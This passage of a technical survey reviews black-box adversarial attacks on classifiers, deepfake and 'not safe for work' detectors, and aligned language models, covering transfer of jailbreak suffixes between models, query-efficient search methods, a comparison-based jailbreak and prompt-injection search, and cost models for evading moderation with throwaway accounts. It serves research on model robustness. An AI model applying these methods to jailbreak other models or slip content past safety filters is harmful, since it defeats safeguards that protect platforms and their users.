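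A substitute can support an effective attack even if it classifies less accurately than the target. In the attack on MetaMind, one substitute started from 150 images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits that had also supplied the target's training data. It classified 81% of test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and it classified 67% correctly. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

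The table shows how the share of adversarial examples that the Amazon and Google models misclassified depended on the number of queries used to train the substitute.

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
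| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements extended only a random selection of the inputs in later rounds and reversed the direction of the step from time to time. They cut the number of queries by more than two-thirds with little or no loss of success. A logistic regression substitute, much simpler than a neural network, did especially well against Amazon's model with 800 queries. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression.

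These rates come from an easy case. The images were small and grey, and the attack could change each value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 budget now common for photographs. A change that large leaves a digit readable but would be obvious in a photograph. The experiment still showed that an attacker can build a useful substitute from labels alone. The attack also worked on a target whose masked gradients had stopped a direct white-box attack, because the substitute's gradients were not masked.

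### Detectors of generated images

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) measured the gap between white-box and transfer attacks on a single model. Their main target was a published detector that separates real photographs from computer-generated ones. Its developers had trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from the image generator ProGAN, and it also recognised the output of ten other generators.

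Carlini and Farid measured the detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photograph, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Before any attack, the detector's AUC was about 0.96.

With white-box access, changing each pixel value by at most one of its 255 steps reduced the AUC to 0.0005, so the detector almost always rated the fakes as more genuine than the real photographs. For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller and less accurate substitute, with an AUC of 0.85. Images altered to fool the substitute, within the same limit, reduced its AUC to 0.003 and the target detector's to 0.22. The comparison is not exact, because the transfer test used images from one generator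 and the white-box test used a mixed collection. Still, a tester with only the transfer attack would have correctly judged the detector unsafe but underestimated how completely it could fail.

Other classifiers may be harder to fool than this detector, which failed under changes roughly ten times smaller than those needed to fool an ordinary image classifier. Carlini and Farid suspected that it had learned traces of JPEG compression in its training data. They also pointed out that someone who needs a fake profile picture does not need one particular face. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, an attacker who keeps uploading different ones will need ten tries on average to get one through.

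Later research found the same weakness in other detectors. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) cites attacks, some white-box and some black-box, that cut the accuracy of leading detectors by about 70% to 99.9%. It also describes a method that makes fakes statistically more like real photographs while searching for an adversarial example. These fakes evade a wider range of detectors because many detectors rely on statistical differences between real and fake images.

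### Improving transfer

An adversarial example can fit the substitute too closely, exploiting quirks that the target does not share. Most methods of improving transfer try to prevent this, much as practising on varied questions makes a student less likely to memorise the answers to one set. Suya and colleagues' survey groups the methods by what they change.

An ensemble attack uses several substitutes and looks for a change that misleads all of them, on the reasoning that an error common to five models is more likely to extend to a sixth. Input augmentation applies random resizing, shifts or other transformations at each step, so that the change has to work on many versions of the picture. With $K$ substitutes $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and a random transformation $T$, the two ideas combine into one search:

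$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L\big(s_k(T(x+\delta)),\,c(x)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient stabilisation changes how the attacker searches. The gradient at one point can reflect a small irregularity in the substitute, so the attacker averages it with gradients from earlier steps or nearby points and follows the smoother direction.

Other attacks target the substitute's intermediate layers, whose features may be more general than its final answers. Others use substitutes chosen and trained specifically for transfer. Many of these methods can be combined, but Suya and colleagues found that researchers had not explored some promising combinations. Published comparisons also tend to fix the number of steps and leave out running time.

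### Transfer between language models

Zou, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that jailbreaks found on open models also work on closed ones. Their substitutes were versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They used these models' gradients to search for suffixes, text that a user adds to the end of a request, and optimised each suffix on 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes with 388 harmful requests on five commercial models of the time. The table gives the attack success rates.

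| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is for an attacker who tries one suffix after another on the same request and needs only one to work. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. The rates for a single suffix are closer to what an attacker could expect from one message. All these figures are historical, since Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected the suffixes to stop working.

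Overfitting occurred here too. In a run on four substitutes, transfer to the closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, although the suffix kept improving slightly on the substitutes.

The success rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this training made Vicuna a partial copy of one of the targets, and that attacks transfer much better between image classifiers when one is a copy of the other. They suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether success rates on those models would rise.

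Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how widely such suffixes transfer. They generated new suffixes on the same combinations of substitutes and measured how much each one raised the rate of harmful answers from 13 open models. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Developers had trained all three for safety by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had only learned to imitate safe answers were much easier to attack.

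Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This was partly because the search failed to find working suffixes. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both versions together produced no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and did not claim that no transferable suffixes exist for these models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues, but rule out the broad reading that a suffix found on one model will generally work on others.

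Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for the conditions under which transfer occurs. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts of 33 kinds on 20 open models, with ten answers per prompt, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure how alike two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's internal representations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

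$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

Angell and colleagues then ran a version of the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed, with open models as targets. They trained substitutes to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity between substitute and target rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and jailbreaks transferred better in all three pairs they tried. They sent the target no harmful requests during training, so a company that watches only for flagged queries would have had no warning.

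Ball and colleagues studied individual suffixes, generating 10,000 for each of four open models. Suffixes transferred better from a strongly safety-trained model, Llama 3.2, to a weaker one, Qwen 2.5, than in the other direction. They also measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference in its internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts. A suffix was more likely to transfer if it pushed the activity strongly away from refusal, and a request was easier to jailbreak if it activated refusal only weakly on its own. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

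Whether an attack transfers also depends on its form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared jailbreaks written as text with ones that alter the numerical vectors inside a model. Text attacks transferred between language models, but the attacks on internal vectors did not, even between models whose vectors have the same length. This need not conflict with the finding that similar representations help transfer, because the similarity measure used by Angell and colleagues depends only on which prompts are neighbours. Two models can score as similar even if they encode those prompts with quite different numbers, so a vector made for one may be meaningless in the other, even though both can process the same text.

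### Substitutes trained on the target's data

An attacker can use inside knowledge in a black-box attack when choosing the substitute's training data. Carlini and Farid trained their substitute on images from ProGAN, the generator that also produced training images for the target, and on the real photographs used to train ProGAN. They could do this because the detector's developers had published their method. Someone attacking a social network's private detector might guess its general type but would probably not know which generator supplied its training images. The AUC of 0.22 is therefore the result for an outsider who knows a lot about how the target was trained.

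The early attack on MetaMind gives a rough estimate of how much it helps an attacker to have data similar to the target's training data. The attack started with 150 images from MNIST's test set, which is separate from the training set but drawn from the same source. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) therefore overstates the attacker's access when it describes the original substitute attack as giving the attacker part of the training data. Replacing the 150 images with the digits drawn on a trackpad lowered the success rate by about five and a half percentage points, although the trackpad set was also smaller. The drop could be much larger for a target trained on a private collection of photographs, which an outsider cannot easily imitate.

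According to Suya and colleagues, researchers have most often studied transfer with a ready-made substitute whose training data closely matches the target's, which real attackers seldom have. Language models are a partial exception, because any customer can train a substitute on a model's answers. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have inflated the success rate on GPT-3.5, but outsiders could also obtain such answers.

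A test with a substitute model is realistic only if the attacker in the threat model could obtain the substitute's training data. If engineers at an image-sharing site train a substitute on pictures that the site's moderators have removed, attacks built on it will probably transfer better than attacks built on any substitute an uploader could train on public images. Their success rate would then overstate the risk from uploaders.

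## Attacks built from repeated queries

An uploader who cannot build a good substitute model can run a query-based attack on the site's classifier instead. The uploader needs no training data for this and finds out at once when a picture passes. However, the attack can take many queries, and the number depends largely on how much information the classifier returns each time.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

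Suppose the site displayed a score $F(x)$ for how likely a picture $x$ is to be acceptable. The uploader wants to raise this score and can measure its gradient by finite differences. This means raising one value in the picture by a small amount $h$, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{F(x+he_i)-F(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is accurate when $h$ is small, but each value requires two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes about 301,000 queries and a ten-step attack would take about three million.

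Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, reduced the number of queries by changing values in groups. The attacker picks several values at random, shifts them together, and assigns each the group's average slope. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images, groups of eight reduced the queries needed to estimate one gradient from 6,144 to 768. A ten-step attack took 7,680 queries per image and fooled one network on 99% of images, compared with 100% for the version without groups. By their count, an earlier attack called ZOO, which estimated slopes one value at a time, used about 510,000 queries per image.

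They also attacked two live services run by Clarifai. Against its detector of "not safe for work" images, they succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with around 200 queries per image, which took about a minute. However, the sample was small and they had chosen the images themselves. Clarifai's separate content-moderation model labelled a photograph of a white drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, they had altered the photograph so that the model labelled it "safe" with a confidence of 0.67. They had allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 of its 255 steps, twice the usual limit.

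These tests come close to the uploader's situation, except that a social-media site would not return precise scores as Clarifai did, and the attack works less well without them. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of their own test models to two decimal places and left the attack's settings unchanged, no version of the attack succeeded more than 28% of the time. A small change to the picture often moves the score too little to change its rounded value, so the two queries return the same number and the attack estimates a slope of zero.

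A different way to save queries is to measure the slope along random directions, a method known as natural evolution strategies. The attacker draws $m$ patterns of random noise $u_1,\dots,u_m$, each as large as the picture, then adds and subtracts each one:

$$g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it gives a higher score than subtracting it, and a negative weight otherwise. The average of $g$ over many draws equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of $F$. The attacker moves each value in the picture a small step in the direction given by the sign of $g$, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the process with new noise.

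*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the 2018 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, used 25 such pairs, or 50 queries, for each estimate. An estimate from so few queries is very noisy. If the score changes roughly linearly over such small distances, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/150{,}528}$, or 0.013, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 a right angle. The attack works because it takes hundreds of steps, each slightly in the right direction, and their effects add up. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The median attack took 11,550 queries, whereas estimating a single full gradient for an image of that size would have taken 536,406.

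Random directions are not always the better choice. Bhagoji and colleagues compared their groups with an equivalent of the random-direction method on CIFAR-10, with 7,680 queries each. The groups succeeded on 99% of images and the random directions on 88%, but the random directions changed the images less on average. Bhagoji and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, and they found the random-direction method sensitive to its settings.

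### Random search

An attacker who can see a model's scores can also work without a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and either add it to the image or subtract it, depending on the scores. Their program has fewer than 20 lines of code, and they used it on both research models and Google Cloud Vision.

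Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed a more efficient version. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by the full $\epsilon$.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the change inside it to either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
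3. The attacker queries the model and computes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin has fallen, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker removes it.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the margin drops below zero, which means that the model has made an error.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps. It fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on every photograph that the network had originally classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. The next-best attack needed 129 queries on average, and an older method based on estimated gradients needed 727. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the photographs.

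Much of the saving in queries comes from the shape of the change. Changing scattered pixels instead of squares, with a separate random sign for each value, raised the average from 73 queries to 401. These networks process a picture through small square windows, and a solid square completely fills more of those windows than scattered pixels covering the same area. The attacker doesn't see the weights but relies on a good guess about the type of network.

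These low counts are for untargeted attacks, so they are not comparable with the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed for a targeted one.

Random search is also useful to testers who have the model's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a well-known model trained to resist L-infinity changes to handwritten digits. They allowed L2 changes of up to 2.5, a setting in which the model's gradients are misleading. A standard white-box attack, restarted 100 times, reduced the model's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness only if the white-box tester has found the worst case, and a tester who relied on gradients here would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

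### Three levels of feedback

Ilyas and colleagues defined three settings that they considered closer to real services than unlimited access to every score. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the scores but can send only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees labels but no scores. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

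| Setting | What the attacker saw in the test | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | The top class | 90% | 2.7 million |

With partial information, the attacker cannot start from the original picture, because the model's results for it don't include a score for the chosen wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues started instead from a picture of that class. They blended in the original a little at a time, and between blends they used estimated gradients to keep the wrong class in the results.

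For the label-only setting, the researchers had to construct a score. They added small random noise to the current picture 50 times and counted how often the model still chose the wrong class. The more often the picture keeps that label under noise, the farther it probably is from the edge of that class's region. Each score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate needs 50 scores, so each step takes 2,500 queries. This accounts for most of the increase to 2.7 million. The researchers ran this test on only 100 images instead of 1,000.

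Ilyas and colleagues also ran the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data, unlike the model that Papernot and colleagues attacked in 2016. Cloud Vision returned at most ten labels per picture, with scores that did not behave like probabilities, and Google did not publish the full list of labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that Cloud Vision still labelled "dog". Each pixel value could differ from theTARGET skiers photograph by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their other tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) dates the attack to December 2017 and estimates that it took about 20,000 queries. The result shows that the method could work on a commercial service at that time, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success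 rate.

### Following the boundary

An uploader who sees only "posted" or "blocked" can start from a picture that already passes, such as a photograph of a cat, and gradually make it look more like the forbidden one without letting the site block it. Starting from the forbidden picture doesn't help, because small changes to it all get the same result.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues takes a random walk from a misclassified picture towards the original. At each step, the attacker first moves sideways, to a random nearby picture that is equally far from the original. If the model still misclassifies the picture, the attacker then moves slightly towards the original. The attacker shortens the sideways moves when only a small share of them lead to misclassified pictures, and can lengthen them when about half or more do, because the boundary is then nearly flat at that scale.

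This simple method found changes about as small as those from the best white-box attacks of 2017, but it used far more queries. On ResNet-50 it took 1.2 million queries on average to reach the point where further steps no longer brought the picture closer to the original. A leading white-box attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. But an attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat in a picture that the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

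Clarifai's brand and celebrity models were harder to fool than research models. Brendel and colleagues fooled them on a few pictures with changes as tiny as those that worked on research models. Most pictures needed changes at least 10,000 times larger in mean squared error, which left slightly visible noise in some of them.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, pointed out that the Boundary Attack wastes information when it discards a failed move, since a failure also says something about where the boundary is. Their attack repeats three steps:

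1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker blends the misclassified picture with the original and halves the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its starting length.
2. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker sends many slightly different versions of the picture at the boundary and records which ones the model misclassifies.
3. **Step and repeat.** The attacker moves in the estimated direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result, and then returns to step 1.

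The estimate in step 2 resembles the one for scores, but uses only signs. Let $z$ be the picture at the boundary, $u_1,\dots,u_B$ random directions of length 1, and $r$ a small distance. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the model misclassifies a picture and $-1$ if it does not. The estimate is

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(z+r\,u_b)\,u_b$$

The uploader adds 100 different faint noise patterns to a picture that only just passes. The site posts about half of the results and blocks the rest, and each block could count against the account. The average of the patterns that passed, minus the average of those that failed, points away from the blocked region. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected estimate approaches the true gradient's direction as $r$ shrinks, but only at the boundary. Further away, all 100 results would be the same and the estimate would be pure noise, so the attack begins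 each round by finding the boundary again.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 photographs. The table shows the median L2 distance between the original and altered photographs after a given number of queries.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
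| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

After 1,000 queries, the median image produced by untargeted HopSkipJump was within the L2 budget of 10 that Debenedetti and colleagues later used, whereas the median for the targeted version was outside it even after 20,000. Targeted HopSkipJump matched a leading white-box attack with 5,000 to 10,000 queries on the small CIFAR-10 images, but not within 25,000 queries on larger photographs.

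### How far query counts fell

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later work reduced that number by one to three orders of magnitude. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and measured the median number of queries needed to bring the median change within a fixed size limit.

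| Attack | Budget | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Opt | L2 of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-Opt | L2 of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 |

Opt and Sign-Opt differ mainly in how they test a direction. Opt measures the distance to the boundary along each random direction by binary search, which takes several queries. Sign-Opt uses one query to check whether the new direction brings the boundary closer. Each test gives less information, but the attacker can run many more of them with the same number of queries.

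RayS works like random search but uses only the model's predicted labels. Its search direction raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount. The attacker flips the signs of the changes inside a rectangle and keeps the flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction. The survey by Mahmood and Rathbun cites another label-only attack, SurFree, that needs 500 queries or fewer.

Query counts have fallen partly because the goal is looser. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries to converge in 2017 but only 4,555 to reach an L2 distance of 10 in the later test, where HopSkipJump was less than three times as fast. Chen and colleagues, however, found the Boundary Attack still at a median distance of about 32 after 5,000 queries, more than three times the distance that Debenedetti and colleagues reached with fewer queries. Both used ResNet-50, so the difference probably comes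 from the implementations, the starting pictures or the choice of photographs. A query count is therefore of little use without the budget and the test conditions. All these counts are for bare networks, and the attacks can fail when a site resizes or compresses each picture first.

An attacker can combine queries with a substitute model. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the Boundary Attack that uses a substitute's gradients to choose more promising moves, which greatly reduces the number of queries. The substitute does not have to be good enough for a direct transfer attack, because the attacker can use the target's outputs to correct its errors. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the substitute is to the target.

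### Searching with text

Not all of these methods work on language models. An attacker can halve the interval between two images by blending them, but this has no direct equivalent for text because there is no text halfway between two words. Random search still works because it requires only a way to propose a change and tell whether it helped.

Another language model can propose changes by reading the target's last reply and rewriting the attempt. PAIR is an attack of this kind, and its paper's title mentions twenty queries. Evolutionary search instead keeps a group of candidates and produces new ones from those that did best. *ThinkTrap* (2025) adapts this to text by searching over lists of numbers and converting each list into a prompt. Its goal is to waste a service's computing power, so it scores each candidate by the length of the reply.

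An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding it for successful rewrites. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model reduced the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Against models that generate text, it did better than a strong optimisation method in four of six settings. The attacking model learns from the target's responses, so the attack may take more than 20 queries when training is included. Researchers have also used search and reinforcement learning to break published defences for language models.

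When the target is a language model, attackers find it harder to tell whether a change to the input helped. Log-probabilities can serve as a score, but many services return only text, and a refusal usually looks much the same however close the attempt came to succeeding. Attackers have therefore relied on a substitute model or had another language model grade the replies, though neither is sure to match the target's behaviour.

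Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, got a signal from the target itself. They first asked a vision-language model to rate its confidence that a picture contained a dog, but the ratings were almost always 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to reveal small improvements. Comparisons worked much better. The attack is a random search that shows the model two versions of an input, asks which is closer to the attacker's goal, and keeps a change whenever the model picks the new version. The model's choices usually agreed with its hidden scores, and most wrongly accepted changes occurred when the two versions were nearly equal.

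The jailbreak tests used 50 harmful requests, with up to 200 queries allowed for each. Two other language models judged whether the replies were harmful. The table gives the success rates on four closed models.

| Model | Before the search | After the search | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
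| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

These counts are far lower than those for images, but the search began with text that other researchers had already tailored to particular models. That text alone succeeded on more than half the requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and the counts leave out the work of writing it. The search also had no perturbation budget of the kind used for images, only a limit on the length of the added text.

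In 56 prompt-injection tests, the search raised success rates on five models from 23–42% to 55–88%. On GPT-4o, its success rate was 75.0%, compared with 76.8% for an attack that could see log-probabilities. A company that hides log-probabilities may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

Zhang and colleagues also altered 57 photographs to mislead models that accept images, with a limit of 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual size. The search alone succeeded between 5% and 51% of the time. It did better when it started from adversarial examples made on substitute models. On Claude Opus 4, for instance, the search alone succeeded on 26.3% of the photographs, transfer alone on 31.6%, and the two combined on 64.9%.

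Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at comparing inputs, but their results only partly support this. In Qwen, a family of open models, the attack's success rate on photographs rose from 5% on the smallest version, which always chose the first option, to 47% on the largest. But the jailbreak search did much worse on Claude Sonnet 4 than on the older Sonnet 3.5. A model can also be good at comparing inputs and still refuse to do so, as GPT-4o mini did throughout the jailbreak tests, leaving the attacker with nothing to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons and watching for long runs of nearly identical queries.

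## What an attack costs

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive, but the uploader's queries differ greatly in price. If the site posts a picture, the uploader has lost a few seconds. If the site blocks it, the account moves closer to suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

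Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the classifier flags. Every query has a base cost $c_0$, such as bandwidth or a fee. A flagged query adds $c_{\text{flagged}}$, which covers restrictions, bans and the trouble of getting a new account. Earlier work minimised $Q_{\text{total}}$, which amounts to setting $c_{\text{flagged}}$ to zero.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for six attacks on ResNet-50, treating the photograph's original class as the one the filter blocks. The last column of the table shows how many accounts an attacker would need if they abandoned each one after seven flags. Under Meta's rules in 2023, the seventh violation brought a one-day ban on posting.

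| Attack | Budget | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 711 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 549 |
| Sign-Opt | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 256 |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) | 35 |

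The Boundary Attack uses fewer than half as many queries in total as Opt, but it reduces the number of flagged queries by less than a quarter.

At least half the queries are flagged because these attacks work close to the decision boundary. The attacker can't predict the result of a query there, so each query gives about one bit of information, or about two bits for each flagged query.

### Trading flagged queries for unflagged ones

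Debenedetti and colleagues found a cheaper method in an old puzzle. Someone with only a few eggs has to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. For the uploader, the ground floor is a cat photograph that passes the filter, the top floor is the forbidden picture, and the floors between are blends of the two. An egg breaks whenever the site blocks a blend. With 1,000 steps between the two pictures, the uploader can find the boundary in several ways:

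- **Bisection.** The uploader halves the interval with each query, as HopSkipJump does. This takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged.
- **Two-stage search.** The uploader moves from the cat towards the forbidden picture in jumps of about 32 steps until the site blocks one, then returns to the last blend that passed and continues one step at a time. This takes up to about 63 queries, with 2 flagged.
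- **Line search.** The uploader starts at the cat and moves one step at a time. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.

All three locate the boundary to the same precision, about ten bits. In the table, each query adds a base amount of 1 to the total.

| Added cost of a flagged query | Bisection | Two-stage search | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 65 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 60 | 83 | 1,010 |
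| 100 | 510 | 263 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 5,010 | 2,063 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,010 | 20,063 | 11,000 |

Bisection is cheapest until a flag costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary query. The two-stage search is then cheapest up to a ratio of about 937, above which the line search is cheapest. These ratios assume the worst-case number of queries for the two slower searches. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, those searches take about half as many queries on average, and the ratios fall to about 7 and 470.

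The savings in a full attack depend on the share of its queries used for such searches. RayS uses nearly two-thirds of its queries for them. Debenedetti and colleagues cut its flagged queries on ResNet-50 from 244 to about 103 by stopping each line search as soon as it found a clear improvement, but total queries rose from 328 to about 390. This lowers the attack's total cost even if each flag adds only half the cost of an ordinary query. A version with two-stage searches used fewer flagged queries and fewer queries overall than the original.

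HopSkipJump is harder to improve because it uses 93% of its queries to test single points. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its random tests with Opt's distance measurements, which can use line searches. Flagged queries fell from 953 to about 611, but unflagged queries rose about 1,400-fold, to more than 1.1 million. Under the cost formula, the change is worthwhile only if one flagged query counts for more than about 3,300 ordinary ones. Across the L2 attacks, the versions with the fewest flagged queries needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals. The researchers concluded that L2 attacks of this kind may not be worth running against a real system.

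### A test on a commercial detector

The same researchers tried RayS and their modified version on a commercial detector of "not safe for work" images. They used 200 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, that another classifier had confidently labelled unsafe. The detector scored each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The table shows what each attack needed to bring the median change down to 32/255.

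| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The modified attack halved the number of accounts needed but modestly increased the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues report an increase by a factor of 1.21, although their totals give a factor of 1.38.

The changes to the images were visible to people, but the unsafe content remained. The commercial detector was much harder to evade than the research models, probably because a real service accepts only whole-number pixel values. This test used 200 images, while earlier tests of such attacks on commercial systems had used three to five.

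The numbers of accounts are hypothetical. The company expects the detector's customers to send it unsafe pictures, so it charges the same for every query and has no reason to ban anyone for a flag. The researchers measured how many flags an attack causes, but they had to estimate the penalty for each flag from other companies' published rules.

### The price of a flag

In 2023, Facebook restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in a single album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues guessed to mean five to ten. They concluded that a query flagged as a violation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. This ratio assumes that new accounts are the attacker's main expense and that the attack should take no more than a few days.

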